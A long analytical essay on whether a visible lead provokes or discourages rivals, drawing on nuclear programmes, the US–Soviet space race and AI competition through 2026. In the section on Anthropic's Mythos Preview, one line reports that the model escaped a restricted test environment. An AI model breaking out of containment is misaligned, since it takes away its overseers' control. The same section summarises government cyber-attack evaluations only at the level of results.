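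The South African case is weaker evidence for the value of secrecy than it looks, because there was probably no race to prevent. The superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons each and no reason to race against a country with six, though they might have punished or isolated it. South Africa's neighbours had more reason to fear its bombs but little ability to build their own. The secrecy was also incomplete. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exports of nuclear fuel when South Africa refused to allow inspections. Secrecy may still have spared the country a harsher response.

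### Whether any state gave up because a rival was ahead

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that states behave cautiously when they know they are far behind. They argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil accepted help with civilian nuclear technology because they were so far behind the nuclear powers that racing was futile, and because they feared retaliation.

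The effect of the gap is difficult to separate from the other pressures on these countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them technology if they gave up the bomb, and they risked sanctions or isolation if they pursued it. Argentina and Brazil also saw each other, rather than the nuclear powers, as their main rivals, and neither had a bomb to display.

Security guarantees can make it look as though a rival's lead caused a state to give up. Japan and West Germany did without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. They could accept being behind the Soviet Union because their ally was not. Such a guarantee makes defeat less likely for the state that is behind, whereas a rival's display only shows that state it is losing. North Korea had much less reason to trust such protection and built nuclear weapons despite being very far behind. Emery-Xu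 and colleagues attribute its choice to high enmity.

A convincing example of discouragement would be a state with a serious weapons programme that learned a hostile rival was far ahead and then stopped, without protection, payment or threats from anyone else. Neither Germany nor South Africa fits, because Germany stopped without knowing about the American lead and South Africa gave up weapons it had already built. The Soviet Union had the best reason to quit in 1945, when its cities were in ruins and only its rival had the bomb, but it accelerated its programme. Other governments may have considered a bomb and dropped the idea because they were so far behind, but projects that never started leave few records.

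### Why a late bomb was still worth having

A nuclear weapon keeps most of its value even if a rival built one first. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States, according to Holloway, but each could still destroy much of a city. The State Department's estimate of September 1961 called even the small Soviet missile force "a grave threat" to some American cities. Khrushchev could not have won a nuclear war with 10 or 25 missile launchers, but he could have done severe damage to the United States.

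A state that was far behind therefore had a good reason to keep building. It only had to finish before the leader could use its advantage to stop it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not stop the Soviet project. Gwern doubts that the first state to develop AGI would use its head start any better.

If a late AI system is still useful to its owner, the nuclear cases suggest that rivals will keep developing their own however large a lead they see. These cases are a poor guide if the first superintelligence could disable every competing project, because a late system would then be worth almost nothing.

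## Sputnik, Apollo and the rival's choice of a new goal

Much of the prize in the space race between the Soviet Union and the United States was the prestige of being first, which the runner-up could not earn by doing the same thing later. A country that finishes its atomic bomb late, by contrast, still has a working bomb. If a visible lead ever makes a rival quit, it should do so in a race for prestige. Each country fell behind at some point and had to respond, the United States to Sputnik and the first human spaceflight, and the Soviet Union later to Apollo.

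### What Sputnik changed in the United States

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a 184-pound sphere carrying two radio transmitters. The United States had its own satellite project, Vanguard, as part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran until the end of 1958. According to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, the Vanguard team was still struggling that day to launch the vehicle that would test the rocket's first stage. Time's *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name* reported that the government had budgeted everything the project's managers had asked for, $110 million by then. The managers were on schedule for their goal, which was to put a satellite in orbit before the research year ended, not to do so before the Soviet Union.

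Specialists had expected the launch of Sputnik. Earlier that week, a Soviet scientist had told a conference in Washington that his country was about to launch a satellite, and the American government had intelligence reports that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to do it. President Eisenhower denied that the two countries were in a race and said that Sputnik did not raise his fears for national security "one iota". The public also reacted slowly at first, and a Newsweek correspondent in Boston reported "massive indifference" the day after the launch. But within a week there was an uproar, and politicians from both parties accused the administration of complacency. Khrushchev's missile claims in the following years added to the alarm.

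Sputnik therefore had its greatest effect on the people who had known least about the gap. In the race models, a laggard is a single decision-maker. But in the United States, the best-informed officials wanted few changes, and voters and politicians pushed them to do more. Some commentators thought the shock would have been milder if the government had published what it knew. According to NASA's history, this is doubtful, because Americans had paid little attention to earlier signs of Soviet progress, including the missile test of August 1957.

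The government restarted an earlier Army satellite project alongside Vanguard. On 6 December, Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite failed. Drew Ex Machina's *Vanguard TV-3* notes that the team had planned a simple test flight, but some people then promoted it as America's answer to Sputnik. The Army's rocket put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 1 February 1958, Greenwich time, just under four months after Sputnik.

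Other changes took longer to have an effect. In 1958 the United States founded NASA, its civilian space agency, and the military research agency now called DARPA. Sputnik had also made Americans worry about their schools, and that year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to support teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, his administration had planned a ten-year, $17.9 billion programme of space exploration. The programme covered far more than Vanguard, and some of the spending would probably have happened without Sputnik.

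The race was less close than the four months between Sputnik and Explorer 1 suggest. Sputnik weighed about eight times as much as the larger of the two satellites that Vanguard had ready. The United States could quickly orbit a satellite of its own, but the Soviet Union kept its lead in powerful rockets for years.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, President Kennedy put off a decision on a Moon programme because the estimated cost, more than $20 billion, seemed too high. A week after the flight, around the time of the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson how the country could catch up. Gagarin's flight was clearly a major reason for the request, but the failure in Cuba may have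 made a success elsewhere more urgent.

Kennedy was looking for a contest the United States could win, whatever its scientific value. His *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) asked whether the country could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, and whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

Hugh Dryden's *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* gave the view from NASA's leadership. Another answer came from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*. He directed one of NASA's centres but wrote as an individual. They judged American chances as follows:

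| Goal | Dryden | Von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in space with a crew | No chance of being first | Not a good chance: the Soviet Union could do it in 1961, the United States in 1964 |
| Soft landing of instruments on the Moon | The Soviet Union could do it at once | A "sporting chance" |
| Flight around the Moon with a crew | A chance, by 1966 | A "sporting chance" with a crew of three, in 1965 or 1966 |
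| Landing on the Moon with a crew, and return | A chance, perhaps in 1967 | An "excellent chance", in 1967 or 1968 |

Von Braun was most hopeful about the hardest goal, landing on the Moon and returning to Earth. The existing Soviet rocket could lift about 14,000 pounds into orbit, enough for a small laboratory. The Moon mission required a rocket about ten times as powerful, and he thought it unlikely that either side had one. The Soviet lead would therefore help much less with a Moon landing than with goals the existing rocket could reach.

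He also warned that the Soviet Union might send one man around the Moon as early as 1962 or 1963 if it left out some emergency safety features that NASA's rules required. A landing was too difficult for a rival to achieve first simply by omitting them.

Dryden also thought American industry could overcome whatever head start the Soviet Union had on a Moon landing, and he doubted that it was very great. He estimated that the Soviet Union had worked for seven years towards putting a person in orbit, while the United States had been trying to do it in less than three. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, agreed that the United States had greater resources and had failed to use them. He warned that other countries would align themselves with whichever side looked like the eventual winner, and that the Soviet lead would soon be too large to overcome. A laggard that believes it can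 still catch up, but soon will not be able to, tries harder at once.

Kennedy asked Congress for the money on 25 May 1961. NASA had suggested promising a Moon landing by the end of the decade instead of by 1967, to leave two more years for unexpected problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.

Dryden's notes also show roughly how much of the effort was new. The Eisenhower administration had already planned a Moon landing for sometime between 1970 and 1975. NASA now estimated that this programme would cost $22.3 billion up to 1970, and that a faster one, with a landing in about 1967, would cost $33.7 billion. The decision to hurry therefore added about $11 billion, or about 50%. Only this increase counts as provocation, although Sputnik may have strongly influenced the earlier plan too.

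### When a more distant goal helps a laggard

When a leader displays its lead, a laggard can respond by accepting that it has lost the current contest and announcing a new one that the leader is not close to winning. But a distant goal does not help every laggard.

Suppose the leader is *h* years ahead, and the laggard then works *r* times as fast. The laggard catches up after *h*/(*r* − 1) years. It should therefore choose a goal that the leader needs longer than that to reach. Von Braun's dates for a space laboratory imply a Soviet lead of about three years, which gives these results for some invented speeds:

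| Laggard's speed compared with the leader's | Time needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| The same | Never |
| 1.25 times | 12 years |
| 1.5 times | 6 years |
| 2 times | 3 years |

The head start can also shrink if the new goal makes past work less useful. If only one year of a three-year head start carries over, a laggard that works 1.5 times as fast catches up in two years instead of six. Von Braun's argument about the larger rocket concerned the head start, and Dryden's argument about American industry concerned speed. A laggard with neither advantage would still lose, but later and at greater expense.

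A rival can also compete in areas the leader is not pursuing. Johnson recommended satellites for communications, weather forecasting and navigation, and believed the Soviet Union had no programmes to build them. They were less dramatic than a Moon landing but could be useful within a few years.

Gagarin's flight showed a real Soviet lead, and it prompted the United States to choose a race to the Moon, which it won. A leader that expects a display of its lead to discourage a rival therefore has to consider which other goals the rival could still pursue.

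### How Apollo drew the Soviet Union in

For three years the Soviet government did not enter the race to the Moon. Sergei Korolev, who ran its largest rocket design bureau, had permission to develop a giant rocket, the N1, but the rocket had no firm mission until 1963. Realtime1960s reports that in October 1963 Khrushchev said his country had no plans at the time to send cosmonauts to the Moon and would learn from the Americans' experience.

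This changed in May 1964, when NASA put an unfinished version of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit as a test. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, Soviet managers could treat the American timetable as tentative until then, but could not ignore a spacecraft in orbit. Two months later Korolev persuaded Khrushchev to compete, and on 3 August the Soviet government issued a decree committing itself to a Moon landing. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2004) considers no other decree more important to Soviet ambitions in space.

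Soviet leaders had thus largely discounted the American promise to land on the Moon, then responded to the Apollo test. But Korolev had already made a landing his priority in 1963, and he was competing with another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, for control of lunar work. He could now cite the Apollo test to argue for a landing.

The Soviet programme took less care in some ways but not in others. To save time and money, its engineers never tested the N1's complete first stage on the ground, even though its 30 engines had to work together. One of Korolev's deputies resigned over this decision in 1964. But in December 1968 the Soviet Union had a chance to send two cosmonauts around the Moon just before Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to orbit it. Soviet officials cancelled the mission after two uncrewed test flights that autumn went wrong on their return to Earth. A rival desperate to catch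 up might have taken the risk, but they refused, perhaps because a dead crew would have destroyed the prestige they hoped to win.

### What the Soviet Union did after Apollo 8

Apollo 8 circled the Moon at Christmas 1968. In January 1969, the officials and designers in charge of Soviet spaceflight met several times to decide what to do. Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo*, published by NASA, reports that Boris Chertok, a leading designer, and a colleague openly admitted that the Soviet Union could no longer land people on the Moon first, which many had privately known for more than a year.

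The Soviet government hurried a robotic probe that might bring back lunar soil before the Americans landed. The designers agreed to continue with the N1, using two rockets for each landing. They also discussed a robotic mission to Mars in 1973, a crewed flight around the planet in 1975 and a landing from 1977. Kennedy had also responded to a rival's lead by choosing a more distant goal, and Mars was further away still. But unlike the United States under Kennedy, the Soviet Union did not have greater resources than its rival. Chertok told one of the meetings that the Soviet space programme had less money than the American one and spent it less rationally.

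A military officer, Viktor Shcheulov, suggested space stations in Earth orbit to soften the effect of American successes. Soviet spokesmen soon began presenting stations and robotic exploration as the country's main goals. In March 1969 officials indefinitely postponed crewed flights around the Moon. By June only eight cosmonauts were training for lunar missions, down from about 25 in early 1968.

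The Soviet N1 moon rocket first flew on 21 February 1969, but its engines shut down after about 70 seconds. Senior officials then pressed for a faster second launch, and engineers did not have time to make all the changes they had proposed. In June, a robotic probe meant to return with lunar soil failed to reach orbit. On 3 July, less than two weeks before the Apollo 11 launch, the second N1 fell back onto its launch pad and destroyed it.

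Soviet work on a Moon landing continued for almost five years after Apollo 11 landed on 20 July. A decree of February 1970 started development of the space stations that became Salyut and eventually Mir, but the Soviet Union still launched two more N1 rockets, in June 1971 and November 1972. Both failed. Readex's *Mishin Control* describes an orbital test of the lunar lander, without a crew, in August 1971. Korolev's successor, Vasily Mishin, had also begun work on a larger landing system for longer stays. The government stopped the project in May 1974.

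### Why the project ended

The Soviet Union lost the race for many reasons, most of which dated from before Apollo 8. It started more than three years late. Its designers fought one another for control, and Korolev was no longer on speaking terms with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading builder of rocket engines. Korolev's death in January 1966 damaged morale, but according to Smithsonian magazine, he would probably have lost even if he had lived. By the time he died, the United States had begun test flights of prototype Apollo hardware, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*.

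Money was scarce because the Soviet Union was also trying to match the United States in nuclear missiles. The same organisations built missiles and space rockets, and the military preferred missiles. Andrei Grechko, who became defence minister in 1967, said, "I am against moon missions." The Soviet government put more into missiles because coming second in that race still added military strength, while coming second to the moon was worth little.

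*1969—The First N-1 Launch*, a chapter of Chertok's memoirs published by NASA, attributes the N1's failures to the lack of ground tests, which is a common explanation. Chertok calls the first crash the logical result of saving money on a test stand. Better testing might have given the Soviet Union a working rocket, but it probably could not have made up for the late start.

The reasons the Soviet Union lost the Moon race do not fully explain why its government abandoned the N1 rocket when it did. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* describes a meeting in early May 1974 of top officials who no longer trusted the rocket's engines. Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Academy of Sciences, said that no scientific project justified the N1 and that the Moon was no longer a priority for scientists. Neither Mishin nor the engines' designer was there to defend the rocket. Glushko, who had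 opposed the N1 for years, then replaced Mishin and had the remaining rockets dismantled.

The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Soviet Race to the Moon* puts more weight on the Americans having arrived first. It says the Soviet government saw no use in spending more on the Moon five years after the Americans had reached it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviets had already lost the race in 1969 and kept working on the program. Technical failure is not a complete explanation either, because a fifth rocket with improved engines was nearly ready, and one official at the meeting reportedly argued for launching it.

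The two explanations work better together, because losing the race to the Moon probably made Soviet leaders less willing to tolerate technical failure and cost. Before Apollo 11, they answered a failed launch by demanding another one quickly. By 1974 they would not pay for one more attempt, even with better engines. Four failures gave them more reason to stop than one had, but a successful fifth launch would also have gained them much less than a success in early 1969.

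The Soviets kept responding to the United States. They soon decided to build a reusable spacecraft similar to the American Space Shuttle, partly because they saw the Shuttle as a military threat.

### Denying that there had been a race

After Apollo 11, the Soviet Union denied that it had tried to reach the Moon first. In 1974 the American newsreader Walter Cronkite said that the Russians had never been in the race. The Soviet government newspaper Izvestiia finally described the Moon programme in August 1989 and put its cost at 4.5 billion roubles (Siddiqi, 2014, *Fighting Each Other*).

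Soviet secrecy made it easier to give up, since a government that never announced a goal does not have to admit failing to reach it. Secrecy also made discouragement hard to see. American intelligence agencies knew about the giant rocket and had satellite pictures of the ruined launch pad, but most Americans could not have known that Apollo had helped to end a Soviet programme. They could have wrongly concluded that Apollo never had a rival to discourage.

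### Early steps and completed prizes

Sputnik, like the first Moon landing, was a first that could happen only once, but it came early in the space race, when many other achievements remained. Losing it gave the United States a reason to work harder for the next one. A Soviet Moon landing after Apollo 11 would have repeated the achievement that both countries had spent years pursuing. Johnson had argued in 1961 that exploring the Moon was essential even for a country that came second, but by 1974 Soviet leaders no longer saw enough value in it.

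These events support the view that displaying an early lead provokes a rival. They give weaker support to the idea that a rival becomes discouraged once someone else has won a prize that cannot be shared. The Soviet Union gave up its goal almost five years later, after repeated technical failures, and it stayed in the wider contest.

Two cases are too few to separate the possible causes of the rivals' different reactions. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, which may explain much of why it reacted differently to losing the Moon race than the United States did to Sputnik. The cases are also not independent, because Apollo was a response to Soviet successes. Few achievements in AI are likely to resemble the first Moon landing, since a developer that reaches a capability second still has a system it can use or sell.

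## How AI developers and governments have reacted to displays of a lead

Rivals have mostly responded to displays of AI capability by promising to catch up. Such promises are easy to make, so a changed budget, release date or safety review is better evidence of a reaction. The display may not have caused such a change, though, because most AI developers were already spending more every year.

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

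In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

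But the State Council had already made AI a priority in July 2015, eight months before the AlphaGo match. The White House published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners another reason to write their own. AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious or more urgent, but China would probably have invested heavily in AI without it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, according to The New York Times, managers at Google had declared a "code red" and moved staff to competing products. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to accept more risk and approve new AI products faster. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Google's response is unusually good evidence of provocation because it included a plan to take less care as well as to work harder.

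Google was already technically competitive when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and it had shown its own conversational model in 2021. Google learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted chatbots and that a competitor would release one despite its errors. Microsoft, which was investing in OpenAI, was also about to add a chatbot to its search engine, which threatened Google's main source of income.

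DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that the American lead was smaller than most people had thought. President Trump called it a wake-up call, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would bring some releases forward. Other supposed reactions don't fit the timing. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project worth up to $500 billion, one day after R1 came out, so they must have planned it earlier. The American government tightened its limits on chip sales that April, but it had been doing so since 2022. R1 is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's release that August of its first downloadable language models since 2019, as Altman had conceded soon after R1 came out that the company might have been wrong to keep its models closed.

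### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to release it to the public. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, mentions a 16-year-old flaw that the model found and repaired in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. The model also escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic gave a limited version to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing and committed $100 million in credits to it.

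Anthropic said its aim was defence, not discouraging rivals. But it did roughly what a leader would do to show its lead without helping rivals catch up. It publicized the model's results and withheld the model from rivals who might have trained their own systems on its answers. One Chinese technology blogger observed that Anthropic was telling people exactly how strong its best model was while refusing to let them use it.

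Rivals had evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack, and cautions that the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

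CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later compared Mythos Preview with other models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores on two cybersecurity tests:

| Model | Developer | Building attacks from known flaws | Solving hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38% | 48% |
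| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21% | 39% |

Mythos Preview had a wide lead over the Chinese model on both tests. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was less clear, since the two models' scores on the puzzles were within the margin of error. A Chinese developer and an American one could therefore have drawn quite different conclusions from the same announcement.

### Reactions in China

Some Chinese commentators were discouraged. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, argued that people only expected laggards to catch up because leaders had always sold access to their best models. If leaders stopped, it said, laggards could no longer train on those models' answers or even see how they solved problems. It described as an illusion the belief that other companies, "especially Chinese ones", would soon catch up. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC expected Project Glasswing to widen the gap in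 AI security, because its members could repair flaws that Chinese companies would have to find for themselves.

None of these writers decides which models a developer trains. The IDC analysts thought Chinese companies would have to rely on their own efforts, which is a reason to spend more rather than give up.

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) argues that Mythos made it more urgent for China to have technology under its own control. Li, who directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an official think tank, saw a threat to national security if other countries cut China off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards. China had pursued technological independence for years before Mythos, so the article shows how supporters of an existing policy used the announcement, not that the announcement changed the policy.

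Li objected less to the model's abilities than to the "exclusive AI club" that could use it. Enmity is fixed in the race models, so they leave out this drawback of restricted access. Keeping an AI model from rivals reduces spillover, but rivals have more reason to fear losing if they learn that a powerful hacking tool exists and that only their opponents may use it.

Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, made a similar complaint. In June 2026 American officials briefly disrupted access to Anthropic's strongest models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 days later with the words "Frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Z.ai cannot have trained the model in those few days, so the disruption influenced the slogan and perhaps the announcement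 date.

### Tang Jie's forecast

Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, gave the boldest response. Elon Musk had predicted that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public, would "probably" arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Shen in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes his reply as a forecast of a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026, but Shen's article and Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* both say the exchange was about Fable 5.

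Tang, Z.ai's chief scientist, had a commercial reason to sound confident that the company could catch up with the Americans. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and CAISI notes that the company had recently announced plans to raise more money through a second listing in Shanghai.

Some reports already said Z.ai had partly caught up. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* summarises a press report in which security researchers said a new Z.ai model could match the latest American models at finding flaws. CAISI's scores show a large gap in building attacks from known flaws. Both can be true because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks.

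### Kimi K3 and the American response

On 16 July 2026, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model was competitive with Fable 5, and charged $15 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months.

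Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the commanding American lead was "gone". Investors seemed to agree, and shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent the next day, though Gordon notes that a sell-off in chip companies had already begun.

UK AISI and CAISI found a much larger gap when they tested K3's cyber skills. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a test with 41 known flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, so Chinese models were improving at the skill Anthropic had publicized.

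K3 also fell in general rankings. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The Chinese developer Moonshot probably did not start building K3 in response to Mythos. It had already released two strong Kimi models in 2026, and work on a model this large would normally begin well before its launch. Mythos may have affected the final months of work or the launch date, but no public evidence shows that it did.

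American officials reacted to K3 with threats. Trump spoke of blocking access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised possible sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Beijing called this "technological bullying". As with DeepSeek R1, the side that was behind had shown that the gap was small, and the leading country looked for ways to widen it. The American models that later overtook K3 are poor evidence of a reaction, because Axios reported when K3 launched that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building them.

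### What changed apart from the talk

The clearest change of plan after Mythos came in Washington, where, according to ChinaTalk, fear of cyberattacks led the White House to in effect require approval of the most advanced models before release. By displaying its lead, Anthropic seems to have made its own government more cautious. The models of a race between two competitors do not include this effect.

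Changes in Beijing are harder to find. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Ten days later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open-source AI and that AI must always remain under human control. A ChinaTalk analyst noted that K3 came out without apparent official scrutiny. Some ChinaTalk writers expected China's government to restrict a model as capable as Mythos to ministries and trusted companies at first, while another thought it might stay secret.

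There is also no good evidence that Chinese developers took less care because of Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2. Neither finding shows that the safeguards would have been stronger without Mythos. GLM-5.2 was probably better than earlier Chinese models on two other measures. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the others CAISI had tested, and it seemed to resist hijacking attempts better than other downloadable models.

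Chinese companies changed which chips they used. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Gordon quotes an adviser who said this would have been inconceivable in October 2022, when the United States introduced broad limits on chip exports. The export limits explain Meituan's choice much better than Mythos does.

Late in the year, some developers seem to have slowed down because they lacked chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Z.ai had delayed releases for this reason and that the gap might grow to nine months. If the gap did grow that much, Tang's forecast was unlikely to hold, but delays caused by a chip shortage are not evidence that a rival's lead discouraged the company.

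### Developers that stopped training frontier models

The best candidates for discouragement are start-ups that gave up building the most advanced general models. Three of them explained why.

Inflection, an American company, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a personal assistant. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection turned to services for businesses, and its new chief executive, Sean White, said later that year that it would no longer compete to build the most advanced models. He did not want to compete with companies that were planning clusters of 100,000 chips. Inflection had far less money than its rivals when it stopped competing, though by its own account its model was nearly as capable as theirs.

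Adept, which wanted to build AI that could operate ordinary software, lost its chief executive and several colleagues to Amazon in June 2024. It decided to focus on products that used its existing models and other available models. The company said that raising money for its own large models would otherwise have taken much of its attention.

In China, Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI stopped training its largest models and moved part of its team to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee said in January 2025 that only the biggest technology companies could afford such models. American export controls had also made the best chips harder for Chinese companies to buy, though Lee emphasised cost. DeepSeek released its R1 model about two weeks after he announced the decision, so R1 cannot have caused it, but it probably gave him less reason to resume training the largest models. By March, 01.AI was selling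 businesses a system built around DeepSeek's models.

All three companies changed their goals instead of closing. Their choices support the idea that second place may not be worth its cost, which is one part of the argument that a visible lead makes rivals quit. A start-up that can build on a competitor's model for a small fee, or for free, gains little by training a slightly worse one. But none of the companies named a particular display as the reason. They knew what the next model would cost and could see that their competitors could afford it.

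Better-funded laggards have not given up. Z.ai's shares fell by almost 30 percent in a day after K3 appeared, but the company released an improved model, GLM-5.3, the following month. Z.ai had surely begun work on the model before K3 came out, but it did not abandon that work afterward.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 range from about four to eight months, partly because they measure different things:

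| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the best American ones since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Downloadable models with closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months behind on average |
| UK AISI | Open models with the leading ones | 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |
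| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, overall | About 8 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in June 2026, overall | Similar to a model released 6 months earlier |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in June 2026, cyber skills only | Similar to a model released 4 months earlier |

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses an index that combines many test results. Its separate figure for downloadable models covers only 2026 and includes models from any country, so the two results alone do not show that China has caught up by three months. The Decoder reported UK AISI's estimate, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported CAISI's figure for DeepSeek.

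scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how it is calculated. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model released in June scores 150, and the nearest American models scored 148 in December and 152 in March. The Chinese model is six months behind the weaker American model and three months behind the stronger one. Drawing a line between the two American scores gives a gap of four and a half months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' results and compare those.

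A lead can look trivial when it is measured by test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart. Scores can be close because a test is too easy to separate the models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 99 percent on one such set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored just under 100. On a private test in which models had to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

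Most of these estimates compare publicly available models, so they can miss those that companies have not released. CAISI did test Mythos Preview, but only after Anthropic chose to reveal it.

### Whether a lead became a reason to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to limit the speed of development. He argued that the American lead over China allowed democracies to slow down, but by no more than that lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. This resembles the rule in *Racing to the precipice* that a leader can take more care when the gap is larger.

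In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would be large enough for the United States to feel comfortable slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. They knew how to widen the gap, through tighter controls on chips and distillation and through faster American progress, including the use of AI to improve AI.

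Qian thinks Americans keep finding reasons to feel threatened even though tests consistently put Chinese models behind. They point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's, although electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. They also worry that Chinese researchers will return home, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. In Qian's view, neither electricity nor talent would let China overtake America during a slowdown, but fear of losing may matter more than the measurements.

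If Qian is right, publishing better estimates of the gap would do little to make the leader more careful. The search for a safe margin could also provoke the laggard. Li described the measures meant to make a slowdown possible, such as limits on chips, as containment.

On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither statement mentions a limit on the pace of development.

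Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to keep competing. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

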